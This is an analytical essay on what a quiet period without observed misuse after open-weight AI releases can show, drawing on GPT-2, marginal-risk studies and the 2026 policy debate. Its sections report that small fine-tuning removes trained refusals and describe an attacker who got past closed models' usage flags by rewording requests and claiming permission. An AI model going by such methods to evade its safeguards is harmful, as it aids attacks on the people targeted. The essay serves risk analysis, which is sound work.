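# What the absence of observed misuse after an open-weight release can and cannot show

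## What an open-weight release is and what "no misuse observed" can mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. During training, a computer adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can log their requests and block their access.

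People in the field have long disagreed about whether it is safe to publish the weights of capable models. When months pass after a release with no reports of a serious crime or attack carried out with the model, supporters of open release often take this as evidence that the worry was overblown. Critics answer that the lack of reports shows almost nothing, because much of the harm would be invisible. To judge between them, it helps to know what a developer gives up by publishing weights and how many different situations can lead to "no misuse observed".

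### What the user gets

An open-weight release is physically a file containing the model's weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics chip; the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, as many laptops have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, sets out a range of release options, from models that no outsider can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights with the training data and code. Only the last option matches what programmers mean by "open source", since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, but the weights are enough for misuse.

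Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately on their own computer, whereas questions to a closed model go to the developer's computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run open-weight models: their own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud computers, and commercial services that specialise in hosting models. The developer sees none of this use by default, although a specialised host knows which models its customers run and could help to watch for abuse. Buying the hardware to run the largest models is expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the graphics chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, before the cost of servers. Users can instead rent the hardware or choose a smaller model trained to imitate a large one, which may run on a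 personal computer.

Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. A clinic might do this to adapt a model to medical notes, but the same procedure also works with examples of malicious code.

Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon, and closed services often use a separate filter to screen requests and answers. A person running a downloaded model can leave the filter out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, which makes them only slightly harder to remove, because fine-tuning on a small set of examples in which the model complies will usually undo them. Researchers have tried to build protections that survive fine-tuning, but in August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reported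 that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to defeat the methods then available.

Attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can remove them and repost the model, after which ordinary users only have to download it. Such versions are easy to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

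Removing a model's refusals exposes what it could already do, but does not by itself make it more capable. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested these capabilities when deciding whether to publish its model Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and weapons-related tasks. These versions performed about as well as open-weight models that people could already download, and the company went ahead with the release. Closed models have a milder form of the same weakness. Users sometimes trick them into complying, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted copy, but the developer can notice and respond.

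### What the developer gives up

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model by then, and copies were soon all over the internet.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. When OpenAI released that model, it warned that determined attackers could retrain it for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

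Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can still delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. A developer who keeps a model closed can release its weights later, but an open-weight release cannot be undone.

Along with losing control of the model, the developer can no longer see how people use it. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the hacking-capable model GLM-5.3, state that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of how to enforce laws on abusive sexual imagery, lists the indirect signals that remain: where people host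 a model, who downloads it, how they modify it and pass it on, and what its outputs look like once someone shares them. A developer can also ask for contact details before the download, which records who took a copy but not what they did with it.

Closed developers can miss misuse too. As Kapoor and colleagues observe, a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker, so a log of such requests doesn't show which ones were misuse. But a closed developer that reports no misuse has at least had records to search. Nobody holds such records for all the copies of an open-weight model, so news of misuse has to come mostly from victims, police, security companies or the attackers.

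### Uplift and marginal risk

People in this debate often confuse uplift with marginal risk. Uplift is how much using the model increases an attacker's chance of success or the damage done. If a beginner can open one lock in ten with a library book and five in ten with an instructor's help, the instructor's uplift is four locks in ten. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a town already has a dozen free instructors, another one adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary, however good the lessons are.

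Kapoor and colleagues built a method for assessing open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools such as web search, Wikipedia and Photoshop. An open model that recites facts about a virus adds no risk if anyone can read those facts in Wikipedia. The method requires an assessor to describe the threat, the existing level of risk and the existing defences before claiming that open models make matters worse, and then to consider how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, which meant that those six could not establish an added risk on their own. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong.

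How risky a release appears depends heavily on what it is compared with, and developers tend to compare it with the open-weight models already in circulation. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what existing open models could do in biology, and Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling. The weakness of this baseline is that each release becomes part of the standard for judging the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

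A reported incident of misuse is not enough to prove that a release did harm, because the release may have added no marginal risk. A fraud committed with an open-weight model is misuse, but if the fraudster would have managed equally well with a search engine, the release did not add to the harm.

### Five situations behind the same quiet

A quiet period is the time since a release in which nobody has publicly reported misuse of a stated kind. An act of misuse ends the quiet only if it becomes observed misuse, which means that someone notices the harm, traces it to the model and makes the finding public. That leaves five ways for the quiet to continue:

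- Nobody tried.
- Some people tried and failed.
- Some succeeded, and nobody noticed.
- Victims noticed the harm, but nobody traced it to the model.
- Investigators traced it and did not publish.

To someone who follows the news, all five look identical.

If nobody has tried to misuse the model, no harm has occurred, which is good news but may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and Solaiman and colleagues add that the cost of running large models can deter malicious users. Neither fact limits what the model could do for a more determined user. The reasons for the lack of misuse can also disappear while the weights remain available. Prices may fall, or somebody may post an easy-to-use version without safeguards and a criminal group may hear of it.

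Failed attempts to misuse a model are the best evidence of safety that a period with no observed misuse can contain, because each one tests the model under real conditions. But a hundred failures by amateurs are weak evidence about what a professional team could do, and an attack on a well-defended target may have failed because of the defence rather than the model's limits. Failures also leave few traces, and with no central log of the model's use, an outside observer can rarely tell whether there were a hundred failed attempts or none.

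In every other case the harm has already happened. An intruder may copy a company's files without setting off an alarm. A phishing email doesn't identify the program that wrote it, so the victim may know all about the fraud without knowing anything about the model. Kapoor and colleagues met this problem in early 2024, when sellers on the dark web were advertising tools that supposedly found software flaws automatically, and it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Findings may also stay private because a hacked company prefers not to disclose the attack or the police don't publicize a case for years, so investigators may know of misuse that the public has not observed.

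None of these hidden cases is reassuring, though they aren't necessarily common. The possibility of unseen harm is a reason to ask how much there is, but it doesn't prove that any has occurred.

A period with no observed misuse probably includes a mixture of absent, failed and undetected misuse. With the same model and in the same month, nobody may have tried to build a biological weapon, several people may have failed to break into a network, and a gang may have been writing fraudulent letters to pensioners without being detected. The proportions are what matter, and they will differ by type of harm.

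### Three claims that share one phrase

"No misuse" is also ambiguous about severity. It can mean no misuse at all, no serious misuse, or no catastrophe, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. The claim of no misuse at all is false for open-weight models, because Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The claims worth disputing are about serious misuse and catastrophe.

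Serious misuse would include a break-in that shuts down a hospital, or a fraud that empties many bank accounts. Unnoticed and untraced cases make this claim especially uncertain, because events of this size can do real harm without anyone noticing the model's part in them. Kapoor and colleagues made a careful, narrow version of the claim in February 2024, when they wrote that they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Their statement covers what one group of researchers knew about one activity, at a time when Llama 2 was a prominent open model. Repeating it today as "nobody misuses open models" would drop all of those limits.

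A catastrophe, such as an attack that kills thousands, is much harder to hide, although the perpetrators' use of a model might still escape notice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but add that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is too strong as a general rule, because the absence of a visible disaster is some evidence of safety if a dangerous model would very probably have led to one by now. The evidence is weak if disasters would be rare even with a dangerous model, since most years would pass without one whether or not the model was dangerous.

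Epidemiologists and reliability engineers have long faced similar problems with side effects that no patient has yet shown and machines that have not yet failed. Open-weight models raise several such questions. If no incidents have been reported after some months, how often could they still be happening? How likely is anyone to notice misuse and trace it, and how long does that take? Which harms should have appeared by now if the fears were right? Does a period without reported incidents for earlier models justify any confidence about stronger ones, or about harms worse than any seen so far?

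## The case that a quiet period is reassuring

People who find a quiet period reassuring usually point to a series of releases since 2019 rather than to one model. They argue that warnings preceded each release and that the predicted harms mostly did not occur. Forecasters who repeatedly predict harms that don't occur become somewhat less credible.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion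 in November. It called this a staged release and used the intervals to look for misuse of the smaller models before publishing a larger one.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those taking part showed little understanding of machine learning. Staff found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

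In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to publish the largest one. In November, it published the largest version, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is better evidence than most quiet periods provide, because OpenAI had named the harms in advance, searched for them and said that finding them could stop the release.

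The quiet period after GPT-2's release also showed that a model can do harmful things in a laboratory without many people using it that way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a study by researchers at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real ones from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Someone who knew only these results might have expected a lot of machine-written propaganda in 2019.

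OpenAI acknowledged gaps in its search. Staff could read public forums but not the plans of intelligence services, and Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The quiet of those nine months was also not direct evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models wrote more reliably, so the quiet may partly have reflected that GPT-2 was not yet good enough to be worth the effort for criminals.

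Some observers thought the caution was excessive even then. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and had to start setting them.

### The warnings of 2023

In 2023, researchers published new warnings about what criminals could do with capable open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed several of these warnings. Seger and colleagues had described disinformation, targeted phishing and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hazell had studied phishing scams, and Gopal and colleagues had found that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

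Evidence against the biological warnings soon appeared. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find online.

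The record on hacking was less clean. NTIA noted that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. This single possible case is far less serious than the attacks on infrastructure that some had feared, but it means supporters of open release cannot say that nothing happened.

### Lambert's essay

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model that was strong at finding software flaws, and gave only a few partners access. Commentators began to worry about a similar model that anyone could download. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, responded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects. People had called open-weight models extremely dangerous at the time of GPT-2 and again with GPT-4, he wrote, and both waves of fear "came and went". Many had expected disinformation to make open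 release unacceptable, but in his view disinformation had other bottlenecks. That fits the GPT-2 record, since a propagandist who can produce unlimited text still needs people to read and believe it.

Lambert also argues that few people could run an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. He guesses that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters, when the largest open-weight models had about 1 trillion, and that running it would take around 100 high-end graphics chips at roughly $10,000 a day. If these rough estimates are about right, the cost would exclude amateurs, but a successful ransomware gang or an intelligence service could afford the roughly $300,000 for a month of use. Lambert partly accepts this, as he expects the best attackers to get better tools.

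Lambert also welcomes the delay before open-weight models match a given ability of closed ones, which he estimates at 6 to 18 months. It lets people study a dangerous ability while only a few companies control it, and lets programmers use the closed model to repair important software before attackers have an equally capable one. By August 2026, Scott Alexander put the gap at about six months in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, though he expected governments to act after a first, limited disaster in any case. How much the delay helps depends on how much software gets repaired, which Lambert says he does not know.

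He concedes that the threat to computer systems from a Mythos-level model seems to him more tangible than the dangers people attributed to GPT-4, and that releasing open-weight models above some level of hacking ability may be "morally grey". He returned to the subject in October 2026, after the release of GLM-5.3. He also concedes that open-weight image generators are well past the first red line, because people already use them to make sexual deepfakes of others without consent.

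This second concession can also support his side. When Kapoor and colleagues examined fake sexual imagery in early 2024, they judged that open models added considerable risk. People had been able to make these pictures with Photoshop for years, but a model fine-tuned on one person's face let someone with no skill do it on a laptop or a phone. Within about two years, people had made vast numbers of these images, and researchers and reporters had documented real victims. So when an open-weight model made a harm much easier, people noticed fairly quickly. A supporter of open release can reasonably ask why a comparable wave of hacking or fraud would have escaped attention.

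Some kinds of misuse are easier to notice than others. A fake picture of a real person is evidence in itself, and the victim or someone they know often comes across it, whereas a stolen password carries no trace of the program that helped steal it. The image generators show that observers can notice harm from open-weight models, but not that they would notice every kind equally well.

### Marginal risk and missing evidence

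Kapoor and colleagues supplied much of the reasoning behind the reassuring view, though they claimed less than some who cite them. They concluded that the open models of early 2024 added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for the job, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected input until it crashes. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to the systems they were protecting. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their conclusion assumed defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They also found most earlier misuse studies incomplete, and warned that their own method could not cover dangers nobody had yet thought of.

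NTIA wrote its report for President Biden after receiving 332 public comments. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that the government should restrict open-weight models or that restrictions would never be appropriate, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Supporters of open release can fairly cite this as a decision in their favour, because the agency left the weights available when it lacked proof of danger, though it did not find that the models were safe. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release. It rejected the idea that publishing an unsafe model is wise merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

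Two years later, US policy still left open-weight models largely alone. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In August, the White House showed companies a framework for these voluntary tests, which would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The tests were for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped (Xinhua, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). Open-weight AI did not receive special support either, as it was missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The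 US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

The exemption is little evidence of how safe the models are. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check what evidence, if any, supported the exemption. The exemption also means that the new tests will not supply the pre-release evidence NTIA wanted, at least for the models its report covered.

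### The July 2026 letter and the defenders' case

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. By 3 August there were more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Interconnects AI, which is the name of Lambert's publication. Anthropic had still not signed, though according to Astral Codex Ten, it had said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), read the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights.

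Many of the signatories would make money from wider use of these models. Shepard (2026) pointed out that wider use could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that people use to run models, and Hugging Face hosts the files. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the number of signatures doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in the opposite policy.

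The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still ask for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Under that standard, a quiet period leaves no case for restrictions, because no harm has been demonstrated. But if modified models are hard to trace, some harms will be hard to demonstrate even when they occur.

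The letter's main security argument is that open-weight models help defenders too. Attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems, rehearse attacks and respond to real ones. An open-weight model suits this work because a hospital or bank can use it without sending private records to another company. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that many people can find, check and repair flaws in open software, whereas only the vendor can repair a closed program. Keeping code secret protects it less than it used to, because AI systems increasingly help attackers work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

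Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, argues more directly from the quiet period. His *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* defends wide access to powerful models in general, not open weights alone. He recalls that when his employers hired people to test their defences by breaking in, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. He thinks attackers could already get into most networks when they chose to, so more unknown software flaws give them little. Defenders, in his view, are short of labour, which AI could provide. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, breaches should have surged by now. He grants that many intrusions go unseen, but an intruder who stays long enough to achieve anything is sometimes caught, so a large increase in hidden attacks should also increase the number discovered.

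Saxe's argument has an advantage over a simple appeal to the lack of reported misuse because it doesn't require tracing particular attacks to particular models. If AI were causing many more breaches, the total would rise even if investigators never identified the software behind any of them. But Saxe gives no breach figures, and a modest rise could go unnoticed amid ordinary year-to-year variation. His argument is therefore strongest against predictions of a sudden collapse in security. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence came to favour doing so.

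### The argument in four premises

People who find a quiet period reassuring argue that critics predicted harm, enough time has passed for it to happen, and people would have seen it if it had, but nobody has. They conclude that the released models are probably not as dangerous as the critics said.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause serious harm by now, and how likely observers were to notice that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both chances were 90%. Harm from a dangerous model would then have come to light 81% of the time, so a quiet period would be good evidence that the model isn't dangerous. If the chance of harm were 50% and the chance of noticing it 20%, there would be a quiet period 90% of the time even with a dangerous model, so the quiet would be very weak evidence.

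| Premise | What people dispute |
|---|---|
| Harm was predicted | Which harms, and how many of each type should have appeared by now |
| Enough time has passed | How low a rate of harm the period rules out, and how long cases take to come to light |
| Harm would be visible | How much misuse anyone notices and traces to a model |
| None is seen | Whether known cases count, and whether they added to existing risk |

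Past predictions of misuse were not all precise. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it named several kinds of misuse but didn't say how many incidents to expect or by when. A quiet period can't clearly refute a forecast like that.

All four premises are about models that people already have. To conclude that the next release will be safe, we must also assume that it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Lambert hesitates to assume this because he thinks fears about a Mythos-level model's hacking ability may be different from the earlier fears that passed.

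## The case that a quiet period shows little

Critics of open release mostly accept that the years since GPT-2 have been quieter than many people feared. They reply that the models released in those years were too weak for the worst kinds of misuse. If so, both sides should have expected a quiet period, and it isn't evidence for either side's view of stronger models. Some critics add that the use of open-weight models is so hard to monitor that misuse might go unobserved even after a harmful release.

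### Greenblatt's threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released a closed model, Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The following month, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated that releasing open-weight models that did give such help would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping such models closed and well guarded.

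Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is an average over possible outcomes, and in most years nobody would die. Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figures killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. If every such pandemic were the size of Covid, 100,000 expected deaths would mean a rise of about 0.3 percentage points; the rise could be smaller if some pandemics were worse. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that publishing the weights would bring ordinary economic benefits that large.

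A quiet period is barely evidence against an estimate like this. If Greenblatt is right that the added risk is 0.3%, a year without an AI-assisted pandemic would still have a probability of 99.7%. Someone who started the year thinking he had a 50% chance of being right should still put that chance at 49.9% at the end of it. Foiled plots and failed attempts should be more common than pandemics, so an intelligence service that tracks them could learn more from their absence than the public can from the absence of a pandemic.

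A reader of the post nevertheless argued from the absence of attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ways terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and people came up with plenty, yet terrorists don't carry out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be bioterrorists substantially lowers the risk. But he thought it hard to be confident that there would be no slightly competent attempts, and a few would be enough to support the low probability he had in mind.

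Greenblatt did not conclude that people should campaign to keep such models closed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights lower it by letting outside researchers study the models freely and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He judges that this benefit probably outweighs the expected pandemic deaths, but he would not campaign for the releases either, because they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. By the same reasoning, weaker open-weight models are easier to accept, since they bring some of the benefit without those deaths. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models are more capable, for instance when they can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help.

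The quiet after GPT-2 and Llama 2 therefore fits his view as well as that of people who were never worried. That defence weakens as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February 2026 that the leading ones were less than a year behind closed models, so by the middle of the year some had probably reached the general ability of Opus 4. General ability is only a rough guide to skill with viruses, and some developers remove dangerous biology from the training data. Still, critics can no longer assume that every available open-weight model is too weak to be dangerous.

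### Finding out from an incident

Greenblatt names a level of ability at which he expects large harm, but developers have not agreed on a level at which to stop. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the dangers of open-weight models "may only become clear after a major misuse". Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. If nobody has tested a model properly, releasing it becomes the test of how dangerous it is, and Özcan and colleagues call each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

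A quiet period after an open-weight release might show little because the release isn't a controlled experiment. In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand what to measure, and they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. After a release, there is no world without the model to compare against, and nobody has the job of counting the harm. Without that measurement, a lack of observed misuse isn't a finding that no misuse occurred.

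But the public can sometimes learn of a danger without a disaster. The spread of fake sexual images revealed one danger of open-weight models through many smaller harms. Özcan and colleagues themselves want assessors to examine models before release and set stricter conditions for more capable ones, which makes sense only if tests can reveal some dangers in advance. They also warn supporters of open models that a single serious incident could turn the public against openness altogether.

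In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson (2026) responds to a long essay on AI risks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay never mentions open-weight models. Amodei's defences include training models to refuse, screening their answers for signs of weapons work, and denying dangerous people access. Dickson points out that these all fail once anyone can download the weights. When he asked other forecasters why they left open models out, most replied that companies or governments with much stronger closed models would neutralise any threat. Dickson doubts this, because open models have lagged behind closed ones by only 6 to 12 months and policing every user would require a worldwide surveillance system that nobody has built.

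The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may therefore act too early and entrench measures that don't work, or wait for proof and leave people exposed. In hacking, for example, attackers can use capable open-weight models entirely offline, and incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

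Attacks increased between 2024 and 2025. One source quoted in the report counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the previous year. The report's experts judged that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware appeared limited, though they thought some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. They also noted that better detection can make attacks seem more frequent. This makes Saxe's proposed sign of trouble, a surge in total breaches, hard to interpret. The total can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and better defences can hide an increase that AI caused.

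### Hacking in private

Saxe thinks open-weight models have removed one reason why little misuse was observed in the past. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Soon afterwards, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a very good model criminals could run in private mattered more than a stronger one that Anthropic kept closed.

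Until then, a criminal who wanted the best AI help had to use a closed service, perhaps under a false account. Even if the model cooperated, the developer kept a record of the criminal's methods and targets, which investigators could read later. Saxe thinks this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. He considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely accepted as good enough for such work. A criminal can fine-tune it to agree to any request and run it on eight high-end graphics chips in a warehouse. He expects an underground trade in access to such models, like the existing trade in stolen passwords.

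If Saxe is right, record-keeping by closed services produced part of the earlier quiet, so that quiet is a poor guide to what attackers will do when no one keeps records. Those records have also supplied some of the best public evidence of misuse. In November 2025, for example, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). If such attackers switch to private copies, these reports will stop, and misuse could appear to fall while it is increasing.

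*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case which suggests that closed services were less of an obstacle than Saxe supposes. A young man in Addis Ababa used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of their usage rules, and he got around these by rewording his requests and stressing that he had permission. The prospect of leaving records plainly did not deter him. The research group OALABS learned about him because someone gave it a copy of his files from a hacked computer, on which he had also edited his CV. Uren thinks he could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine. The case supports the critics' claim that a lot of misuse can escape notice, at least when the attacker is more careful than this one.

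Neither writer wants governments to respond by holding models back. Saxe wants defenders to have the strongest closed models even if some attackers get them too. Uren thinks it is impossible to keep dangerous models from criminals and would rather governments improve the security of computer systems.

### Two kinds of mistake

Uncertainty about hidden harm matters more because developers can't recall copies of a dangerous model once they have published its weights. A developer that wrongly delays a safe model can still publish it later. Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models itself, accepts this asymmetry and adds that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve.

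The asymmetry does not justify every delay. If waiting would reveal nothing and defences would not improve, the developer would only be postponing the same risk. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* is the harm it would then do, and *d* is the chance that waiting reveals the danger in time. Waiting avoids an expected harm of *p* × *d* × *H*, and is worthwhile if this is more than the delay costs. With invented figures of a 5% chance of danger, $10 billion of harm and a 50% chance of finding out in time, the developer should accept a delay that costs up to $250 million.

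A quiet period after release comes too late to inform the decision to publish those weights, although it may inform the next one. Thinking Machines proposes gathering evidence earlier, in stages. A developer would first give a limited group access through its own service, then open the service to the public. It could let customers fine-tune a copy it still hosts, and it would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. A quiet period during the earlier stages is better evidence than one after the weights can be downloaded, because the developer has records to search. But a careful criminal who knows about the records may wait for the weights. The company admits it has not settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it stands to gain from one of the stages it recommends.

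### What delay costs

Supporters of open release object that critics treat delay as having almost no downside. Some research requires the weights. Thinking Machines credits open weights with showing researchers how shallow a model's trained refusals are, which every developer needed to know. It is less clear how much research depends on the largest models. One reader told Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-sized models and mostly worked with much smaller ones.

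Restrictions would also affect competition. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents Silicon Valley start-ups, said a ban would be "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies. He meant a ban on models already in use, which would do far more harm than postponing one new release. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

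Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. Criminals may exploit a software flaw that defenders would have found with the model, and a start-up may fail while waiting for it. A developer also achieves little by holding back a model if a competitor releases a similar one the next month.

Amodei disputes part of this in his July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. A capable model might let an attacker quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas defending a population against it would take years. The harm from delay therefore depends on the field. A hospital's security staff could use a hacking-capable model immediately to find weaknesses, but an open biology model would not give the hospital a vaccine. The programmer antirez replied that open weights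 are the mildest of AI's risks, and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading AI company.

Anthropic sells closed models, so free models threaten its income. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who warned about GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, were Anthropic researchers assessing a competitor's product. Amodei denies wanting protection from competitors. He opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models because he says a ban would not stop criminals, and he wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Commercial interest also doesn't predict every position. OpenAI sells closed models too, but Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that it signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Özcan and colleagues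 work for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has no model to sell.

### Whether any quiet period could count

Supporters of open release can also object that the critics' view can't be tested. If critics take an attack as proof that a model is dangerous, and a lack of attacks as proof only that attackers are hiding, no event could count against their view.

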